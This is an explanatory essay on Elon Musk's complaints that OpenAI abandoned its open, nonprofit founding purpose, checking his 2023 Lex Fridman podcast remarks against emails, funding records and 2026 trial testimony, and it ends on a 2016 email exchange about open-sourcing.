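# Elon Musk's grievances against OpenAI on the Lex Fridman Podcast

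## OpenAI's founding, Musk's departure and his complaints before November 2023

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of its founders and early donors. He left its board in February 2018. As OpenAI took on outside investors, he came to accuse it of abandoning its founding purpose. He repeated the accusation in November 2023 in the 400th episode of the interview podcast hosted by Lex Fridman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Musk had been making it on Twitter since 2020, but had not mentioned OpenAI in three earlier interviews with Fridman. He later took the dispute to court, where a trial ended in a verdict in May 2026.

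### The nonprofit of 2015

A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders. It can take in money and pay salaries, but its assets must serve its stated purpose. Under its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, OpenAI had no stock and was "not organized for the private gain of any person". If it ever closed, any assets left after paying its debts would have to go to another charity or to a government for public use. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. The form lists three directors, including Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

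Three days after the incorporation, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public. Its goal was to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a financial return. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and to share any patents with the world. Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Nine funders, including Musk, together committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Brown, in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*, mistakenly credits the whole pledge to Musk, who later put his own donations at about $100 million.

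Musk's later complaint also depends on the meaning of "open source", which is less simple for an AI model than for ordinary software. Open-sourcing a program means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. An AI model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders who have only a paper, or even the training code, cannot run the model unless they can afford to train it again. So a laboratory can publish a lot of research and still keep its models closed.

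OpenAI's launch post does not contain the phrase "open source". Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves it a lot of discretion. OpenAI made its firmest commitments in its 2016 application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press described in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI told the tax authority that it would regularly release its results and share software "under open source software licenses". It said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations, or for "any role in developing commercial products or equipment", but it did intend to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

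OpenAI's early commitment to openness was real but allowed for exceptions, and the one its founders wrote down was safety. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a planning email that proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In the copy of the launch text that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely"; the version now on OpenAI's site omits the word "safely". On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit" but expected to withhold some technologies later for safety reasons.

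### Musk's exit and the capped-profit company

On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". It said that Tesla's growing AI work might create a conflict of interest. A year later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had to attend to "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at his companies, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019). In another post, which Futurism's *Elon Musk* reproduces, he wrote that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do" and that it was better "to part ways on good terms". He did not name the plans he disliked. According to a timeline OpenAI has since published, his exit followed failed talks in 2017 and 2018 about who would control a for-profit arm and about a merger with Tesla.

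OpenAI created that for-profit arm without him. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it can raise money on that scale only from donors or lenders. The new company, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, could promise investors a limited return. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. A cap that high would limit returns only if the company became enormously valuable, though OpenAI said that success would create far more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

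The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said that Musk was "not formally involved". The arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

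At the launch of the capped-profit company, OpenAI said it was working "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", but this soon changed. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface that let other firms' software send requests to its language model GPT-3 while OpenAI kept the weights. In September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft made a further multibillion-dollar investment, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*.

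By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding most of the details of its research as well as its model weights. The technical report on its new model, GPT-4, left out the size, architecture, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, collected the reactions, including several proposals to rename the company ClosedAI. He also quoted an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, disowned the earlier policy: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever argued that it made no sense to publish AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) if it was going to be as powerful as OpenAI expected. But he conceded that for the moment competition was a bigger reason for secrecy than safety. Secrecy for competitive reasons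 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's old promise not to keep information private for private benefit, and it is some of the best evidence for the "closed" half of Musk's complaint.

### Three interviews without OpenAI

Musk's first interview with Fridman, episode 18 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, came in April 2019, about a month after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Tesla's staff had offered the interview after Fridman's group at MIT published a study of how attentive drivers remain while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Most of the episode is about cars. Near the end, Fridman asked whether current methods would lead to general intelligence. Musk thought that "a few key ideas" were still missing but that it would arrive very quickly, and that people would then have to work out what to do, "if we even have that choice". Fridman's introduction names only Tesla, SpaceX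 and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, before "several other companies". None of Fridman's questions was about OpenAI, and neither man mentions it in the automatic transcript, although the transcript omits some short replies.

Episode 49, from November 2019, came much closer to the subject. Fridman offered three ways of escaping harm from AI: more research on safety, settling other planets, or merging with the machines. Musk replied that there was a "tremendous amount of investment going on in AI" but a lack of it in AI safety. He wanted a government agency to oversee AI, like the US regulators for food and drugs, cars and aircraft. He worried that regulation would come too slowly, saying that regulators usually appear years after a disaster and a public outcry. He gave the example of seat belts, which carmakers had resisted long after their benefits were known. He also cited the tobacco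 industry as an example of how companies can capture the government that is supposed to regulate them.

Musk's other answer to machines surpassing people was Neuralink. In this second *Elon Musk* interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the brain as two layers, a primitive limbic system that produces urges and a much more intelligent cortex that tries to satisfy them. He said an implant might add a third, digital layer that would be more intelligent than either and still coexist peacefully with both. He thought people would never be smarter than a digital supercomputer, so "if you cannot beat them, join them". He put the chance of this working at "above zero percent" and wanted the interface ready before machines surpassed people, or soon after.

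Eight months after the restructuring, and four months after Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, Musk talked to Fridman about underfunded safety work and industries that capture their regulators. He did not bring up OpenAI, which would have been an obvious example, and Fridman did not ask about it.

The third *Elon Musk* interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 252 of December 2021, was much longer and covered rockets, Mars, money, self-driving cars and Tesla's planned humanoid robot. Musk claimed that Tesla had the most advanced AI for dealing with the physical world. On regulation, he now stressed the opposite danger, that laws pile up because nobody removes them, but he was talking about rules in general, not AI. OpenAI again did not come up, though this time one of its directors was probably in the room. Fridman mentioned that Shivon Zilis was "hanging out with us"; she was on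 the nonprofit's board in March 2019, and Hetzner still described her as an OpenAI director in February 2023.

I would not read much into Musk's silence in 2019, when he had just described the parting as friendly. His silence in 2021 is more curious, because by then he had publicly criticised OpenAI several times.

### The complaint on Twitter

Musk was still congratulating OpenAI in August 2018, when its software beat human players at a video game. His tone changed on 17 February 2020, three months after episode 49. The journalist Karen Hao had just published a critical article about the laboratory in MIT Technology Review. According to The Irish Times, she wrote that competition and the need for funding had begun to "erode its founding ideals of transparency, openness, and collaboration". Musk responded that "OpenAI should be more open imo" and, as quoted by Digital Trends (2020), that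 every organisation developing advanced AI "should be regulated, including Tesla".

Brown recorded two further comments Musk made that day. After Microsoft's investment in July 2019, a Twitter user called Smerity had asked whether OpenAI was using the goodwill it had earned as a nonprofit to slip into being a for-profit. Musk now answered the months-old post: "Unfortunately, I must agree that these are reasonable concerns." He also wrote that he had no control over OpenAI and little insight into it, and that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then its research director, was "not high" when it came to safety.

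Musk's complaint began to focus on Microsoft in autumn 2020. On 24 September, two days after Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." CNN (2020) described the licence as exclusive but noted that the extent of the exclusivity was unclear, since other developers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. The deal was good evidence that OpenAI was selling privileged access to its technology. Musk's claim that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI was stronger, because it implied that Microsoft controlled OpenAI's decisions. On paper, the nonprofit's board still controlled them.

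ChatGPT's success led Musk to return to the subject. In December 2022 Musk, who by then owned Twitter, wrote that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data for training. Fortune (2022) reported that he wanted to know more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans because it "was started as open-source & non-profit" and in his view was no longer either.

Musk made the best-known version of his complaint on 17 February 2023, when he wrote that he had named the organisation "Open" AI because it was to be open source, and that he had meant it as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. He said it had since become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", which was "Not what I intended at all." In mid-March he also asked how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million "somehow became a $30B market cap for-profit". He repeated much of this wording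 to Fridman that November.

Parts of Musk's complaint are imprecise. "Maximum-profit" is wrong because OpenAI limited its investors' returns, however generous the limit. The nonprofit had created a for-profit company, which it still governed, rather than becoming one itself. OpenAI's launch post does not mention Google, so the claim about Google rests on Musk's account of his own motives. But "closed source" was a fair description of OpenAI's leading models, and it became more accurate when GPT-4 came out a month later.

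Musk was also becoming a competitor by this time. OpenAI, which is not a neutral source on this, says he started his AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month as his post about the $100 million. In November xAI announced Grok, which Fortune (2023) described as a chatbot to rival ChatGPT. Rivalry between the companies cannot explain Musk's 2020 posts, which came three years before xAI existed, but it is a reason to treat his 2023 statements with more caution, since he then stood to gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation.

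## What Musk said about OpenAI and AI risk in episode 400

Musk's fourth interview with Fridman came out in November 2023, shortly after xAI released Grok. In a conversation of more than two hours, they tried out the chatbot and discussed the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, aliens and the video game Diablo. They spent about three minutes on OpenAI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman asked about the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI as a way to stop one company "running away with AGI". Musk first talked about computing power. When Fridman asked again, Musk said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing" and immediately raised his concern about OpenAI.

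Musk was speaking off the cuff, which excuses some imprecise numbers. But he told much of the same story when he testified in 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Readers can check most of what he said on the podcast against that testimony and the documents from the case.

### Page, Sutskever and the "prime mover"

Musk described himself as "oddly the prime mover behind OpenAI", because it grew out of his arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He said that they had been friends and that he had talked to Page about AI safety while staying at his house, but that Page did not care about it. At one point Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, in this case over digital minds. Google had by then bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and had what Musk called "basically infinite money and compute". Musk feared that a man who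 was careless about the danger controlled all of this.

On the podcast, Musk described Page only as indifferent to safety, but his account at the OpenAI trial was starker. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk placed the exchange at a 2015 meeting where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk also told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'."

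The outline has stayed the same, but both versions come from Musk rather than Page, and Musk stood to gain in his lawsuit from a founding story about safety. Page could have used the word in a philosophical argument about whether digital minds matter and still have cared about human deaths.

Even if Musk remembers the quarrel exactly, it explains why he wanted a new laboratory but not who designed it. Altman did much of the design work. techyes.pages.dev's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, apparently a copy of coverage by the news site The Verge, describes an email in which Altman set out plans for the lab, to which Musk answered "Agree on all." In November 2015 Altman sent Musk a further plan for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit with the two of them and Sutskever on its board. Musk replied, in an email chain OpenAI later published, that it would be "better to have a standard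 C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. Musk's reply fits poorly with his testimony that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to".

Musk told the jury that he had come up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, that he had recruited the key people, and that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the phone. His money and contacts may well have been indispensable, but judging by the emails, he seems to have been one of the two main people behind it.

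His claim that Google had "probably two thirds of all AI researchers in the world" is weaker, and he gave no source for it. The figure is implausible as a count of everyone working on AI, since universities and other companies also employed researchers. Facebook had its own AI laboratory, which Altman cited in October 2015 as a reason not to expect money from Mark Zuckerberg. Musk may have meant a small group of leading specialists. His broader point, that Google was well ahead when he began donating, is less contentious, and Fortune (2023) described its lead as significant.

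Musk told Fridman that his friendship with Page ended over OpenAI, specifically over the recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. He described the contest for Sutskever as "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other", referring to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever changed his mind several times before joining, and Musk called the hire "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". In court, Musk said that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever. Both accounts can be true, since DeepMind belonged to Google. Musk also blamed the hire for the end of the friendship in court, testifying that Page "refused to speak to me ever again". He told Fridman he would like to be friends again.

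Altman's plan to put Sutskever on a small founding board suggests that the founders thought him essential, though nobody can know whether OpenAI would have failed without him. Musk was later less protective of OpenAI's staff. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pointed out that Musk had helped Tesla recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy. Savitt also showed jurors an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Musk answered that people should be free to work where they want.

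### The money

Musk told Fridman that he "provided all of the funding in the beginning, over $40 million". This was his third figure that year. In March he had written that he gave about $100 million. IANS's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reports that he had cut the figure to $50 million by May, and cites another report that could trace only about $15 million to him. OpenAI (2024), a reply to his lawsuit, gives the company's own count.

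| Date | Source of the figure | Musk's donations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk on Twitter | about $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk, revised | about $50 million |
| May 2023 | Press report cited by IANS | about $15 million traceable |
| November 2023 | Musk to Fridman | over $40 million |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | less than $45 million |
| April 2026 | Musk in court | $38 million |

The podcast figure was slightly too high, but much closer than earlier figures. In court, Musk said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", but only after the judge told him to answer the question. He said he had also given his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI "would not exist" without him.

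The word "all" is harder to defend, because OpenAI says other donors gave the nonprofit more than $90 million. Its president, Greg Brockman, put the total from all donors at under $150 million, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, apparently a copy of a WIRED report. By those figures, Musk's $38 million was 25 to 30 percent of what the nonprofit received.

Musk did say "in the beginning", which helps him, and "most of the funding in the beginning" would have been a fair claim. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) describes the original nonprofit as "primarily funded by Musk". Much of the other money arrived after he suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its goal, according to techyes.pages.dev's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's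 battle*, which also appears to copy The Verge. It lists the foundations of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the major donors. Hoffman had started giving earlier. When OpenAI announced Musk's departure from the board in February 2018, it said that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution", and it has since said that he covered salaries when Musk withheld money.

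Musk had also offered far more than he gave. He wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment at its launch, and he promised, in an email OpenAI has published, to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

### "Open", "closed" and "maximum profit"

The rest of the complaint closely followed the wording of his posts that February. He said the "open" in the name was "supposed to mean open source" and that OpenAI had become "closed source for maximum profit, which I think is not good karma".

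At trial, Musk again explained the name by reference to Google, saying its opposite would be "an open-source nonprofit". Altman's plan of November 2015, which Musk had three weeks before the launch, was more guarded. Under its proposed bylaws, OpenAI would have needed the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, so it could have kept its most dangerous work private. In an email exchange with Sutskever the following year, Musk agreed that OpenAI might share less as it got closer to its goal. He may still have expected open source to be the normal practice and secrecy the exception. By 2023, OpenAI was keeping its leading models closed by default.

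In saying "maximum profit", Musk again ignored the cap on investors' returns. He made a better argument in court, where Savitt reminded him of testimony that OpenAI would not be breaking its commitments so long as it capped profits. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* that Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and said that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". OpenAI's first cap was high, at 100 times the investment.

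In these three minutes Musk did not mention Altman or Microsoft, both of whom he later sued. He also did not mention that in 2017 he and the other founders had considered a for-profit subsidiary in which he would hold a majority. He testified that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This complaint is narrower than the one he made to Fridman and easier to reconcile with running xAI.

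### The referee

About eight minutes before the OpenAI remarks, Fridman had asked how Musk's own AI work could avoid becoming a race to AGI against Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk did not say what xAI would do, but said he had been "somewhat of a Cassandra on the subject for over a decade". He proposed a neutral third party, "like a referee", that could go into the leading companies and understand what they were building. Even without enforcement power, he said, it could "at least voice concerns publicly". He gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was warning about AI, and asked, "Now he's not at Google anymore, so who's going to voice the concerns?"

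A referee would fill a gap by having both access to a company's systems and the freedom to speak about them. Employees can see what a company is building, but their jobs and confidentiality agreements discourage them from speaking. People who leave can speak more freely but no longer see the newest systems. The idea is more modest than the government agency Musk had recommended to Fridman in 2019, so it might be easier to set up. But Musk did not say who would appoint the referee or whether a company could refuse to let it in. If entry were voluntary, the least careful developer would have the most reason to refuse. He also did not explain why a public warning would make competing companies slow down.

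He then spent about five minutes on the absurdities of regulation. He said officials had worried that a SpaceX rocket might hit a shark, and had made the company strap a seal to a board and play it sonic booms through headphones. These frustrations may partly explain why he was willing to accept a referee who could speak but had no power to enforce anything.

Musk's record of unheeded warnings about AI rests partly on his own word. His calls for regulation in 2019 and 2020 were public. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he also said at trial that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

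The trial also showed how awkward Musk's position had become. According to Axios, he thought the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the control of anyone hoping to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit. When Savitt asked whether xAI therefore carried the safety risk he attributed to for-profit companies, he said "Yes". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that "despite these risks" their client was building a company in the same field.

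In July 2026, Musk told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but conceded that the effort may have done the opposite of what he intended. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) summarised his view that OpenAI's founding, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he hoped to slow.

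### Fearing AI and wanting it published

If AI might kill everyone, publishing AI models looks reckless. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The investor Vinod Khosla made the objection on national security grounds in March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" he asked (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla thought that AI mattered even more than the atomic bomb and that America had to win a contest with China over it. His firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, but the argument does not depend on his financial stake.

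The best case for publishing rests on a different danger, that a few companies or governments will control the technology. Musk's story about Page describes a version of this danger, since he was frightened by powerful AI in the hands of one company whose leader did not care about safety. Marc Andreessen, another investor, defends open-source AI on similar grounds. He also accepted Khosla's analogy for the sake of argument and said that OpenAI had nothing like the Manhattan Project's armed guards and security vetting, and that he assumed China was already stealing its research. If so, secrecy keeps the technology from the public but not from the rival it is meant to stop. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. Khosla instead concluded from the same weakness that the leading laboratories needed better security and government help.

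Both dangers can be real, and which one matters more probably depends on how capable the model is. Publishing a 2023 chatbot helped researchers and small companies much more than it helped terrorists, but publishing AGI would be different. In his first answer to Fridman, Musk said that running "really deep intelligence" takes a lot of computing power and that nobody could run AGI on a PC in a basement, "at least not yet". Hardware costs limit who can misuse a published model, but they would not stop a government or a large company, and they tend to fall.

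His compromise was to publish "with a slight time delay", perhaps six months. He did not say what the delay was for. It would protect a developer's commercial lead for a while and give others some time to prepare for what the model made possible. But a model that was dangerous in itself would be just as dangerous six months later. A rule based on what a model can do, like the board consent in Altman's 2015 plan, deals with that problem more directly.

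A few minutes later Musk questioned how much publishing a model reveals. "What is the source that is open?" he asked. A model is a giant file of numbers with very few lines of code, and most of the software work goes into separating good data from bad. Published weights do not show what data a model learned from or how its makers chose it, so anyone checking a company's work, as Musk's referee would, needs more than the weights.

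### xAI's own releases

Musk did not promise in this exchange to publish Grok, although Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk Wants to Open Source Grok* interpreted his remarks that way. He had, however, set out a standard that xAI has met once.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2, a permissive open-source licence |
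| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | xAI's own licence, with limits on use |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026; release unconfirmed | |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | None confirmed | |

xAI released Grok-1 about four months after the chatbot's debut and within three weeks of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) described a 318-gigabyte download that needed about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, far more than any home computer has. It was a base model, without the fine-tuning that turns one into a chatbot. xAI published the model's numerical weights but withheld most of the information about what Musk had called the real work, saying little about the training data beyond calling it "a large amount of text data".

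The next release was slower and came with more conditions. Musk described Grok 2.5 as xAI's best model of the previous year, so it was at least seven months old when the weights appeared. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects, requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, and forbids using the model to train other large AI models. Ordinary open-source licences have no such restrictions.

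Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, when it would be a year old. In February 2026, at the end of that period, he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would still release it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). It is unclear whether xAI ever released the weights. A few weeks before Musk's answer, the company had published the code of X's Grok-powered recommendation algorithm, which is not a frontier model. By August 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, had moved on to Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called its flagship.

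OpenAI had meanwhile become somewhat more open. In August 2025, the same month as the Grok 2.5 release, it published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* noted. Both companies were then publishing some models while keeping their best ones closed, which makes Musk's "closed source" criticism of OpenAI much weaker, though he can still argue that only OpenAI had promised the public something else.

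## How Altman and OpenAI answered

Sam Altman first discussed Musk's criticism with Fridman in episode 367, recorded in March 2023, eight months before episode 400. OpenAI released GPT-4 that week, and Musk was attacking the company on Twitter. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that he and Musk agreed on how badly AGI could go and on the need to make it safe. He thought Musk was "really stressed about AGI safety" and had empathy for that, but he was sure there were "some other motivations going on too", which he did not name. He said that Musk was a jerk on Twitter and that he had grown up seeing him as a hero. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) reported a similar mix of insult and respect that month.

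Altman wished Musk would look harder at OpenAI's safety work, but in this exchange he did not say whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He addressed that question more directly when Fridman asked about the company's structure. He said OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, so it needed some of the benefits of capitalism, "but not too much". He added that the nonprofit could still cancel investors' equity, and that newer investors had accepted caps on returns far below the original 100 times their investment. He said this structure freed OpenAI from the incentive to capture unlimited value, an incentive that worried him in other companies. This was a good answer to Musk's "maximum-profit" charge until October 2025, when the restructured company replaced capped returns with ordinary shares.

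Altman also asked Fridman whether OpenAI should open-source GPT-4. Fridman said no, because he knew the people there and trusted them, and Altman wondered what that had to do with it. Altman conceded that the model was "closed in some sense" but said OpenAI gave more people access to it than Google would have. That access is a different benefit from the one Musk wanted, because customers who use a model through OpenAI's interface cannot inspect it or keep a copy, and OpenAI can change or withdraw it.

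### The need for money

On 5 March 2024, days after Musk sued, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues published a reply with excerpts from Musk's emails. They argued that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, that Musk had known this, and that he had agreed to a for-profit company, then left because he could not control it. OpenAI released more emails that December, and the lawsuit made others public, so readers can now check most of the excerpts in context.

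OpenAI did need more money. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that faster hardware was driving progress in AI. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which could cost $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He believed AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. Donors were unlikely to give on that scale. In September, Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

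Musk was open to a new structure by then. In notes that OpenAI published, Brockman recorded him saying on 13 July that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

### The fight over control

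The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and the messages support this. One message between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison with OpenAI, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60 percent. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

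In an email to Sutskever, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. New investors and independent members would then bring the board to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly.

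Under Musk's rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have kept out the new directors who were supposed to dilute his power, even though he was not openly asking for permanent control.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting the plan. Then on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared he would keep that control, whatever he intended at the time, and said OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

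In 2026, Altman told the jury that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Musk said he wanted so much equity because he was OpenAI's biggest financial backer.

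Musk answered the September email within ten minutes. He told the others to leave and start something themselves "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that a day later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. These emails are some of the best documents for Musk's side, because he had made the nonprofit a condition of his money and his co-founders seemed to be accepting it. In its March 2024 reply, OpenAI mentioned only that he withheld funding during the talks.

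### Tesla and the company built without Musk

In January 2018 the founders were considering another way to raise money, selling digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering. On 31 January Musk rejected the idea, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI has since summarised his position as failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but his 31 January email offered two possibilities: a big expansion of Tesla's AI work, or a big expansion of OpenAI funded by more donations.

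Musk narrowed the options to one overnight. Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, wrote to him that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and use the profits from self-driving cars to fund research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever as "exactly right". Karpathy had also warned that if OpenAI could not compete with Google, publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Musk may have been endorsing only the part about Tesla, but he did not object to the argument against publishing, though he later accused OpenAI of abandoning openness.

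Musk was interested in a for-profit that he would lead, or in a merger with Tesla, so it is hard to believe that he objected to profit as such. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk was fine with a for-profit when he thought he could control it, Axios reported. But Musk's openness as a donor to one company with one set of owners doesn't mean he accepted every later one.

Musk's emails from after he left the board are more useful on this point because they concern the company OpenAI actually built. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times. A year later Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company, which set the cap at 100 times, and said OpenAI was discussing a further multibillion-dollar investment. Musk asked OpenAI only to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

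In October 2022, Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and wrote, "This is a bait and switch." Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and offered him equity, which OpenAI says Musk had turned down before. Altman said OpenAI had seen no other way to get the capital it needed. By then OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money and was selling access to its models, although the draft Musk saw in 2019 had described a company working on new technology rather than commercial products. Musk can hardly say that the capped-profit company surprised him, but he has a better case for objecting to how commercial it became.

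### What "Yup" agreed to

OpenAI's best-known evidence on openness is a one-word email, "Yup", which Musk sent five minutes after Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. On 2 January 2016 Musk had forwarded his co-founders a message from someone who argued that open-sourcing AI would not make it safe and might make it more dangerous. Sutskever explained that if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that everyone should benefit from the results of AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

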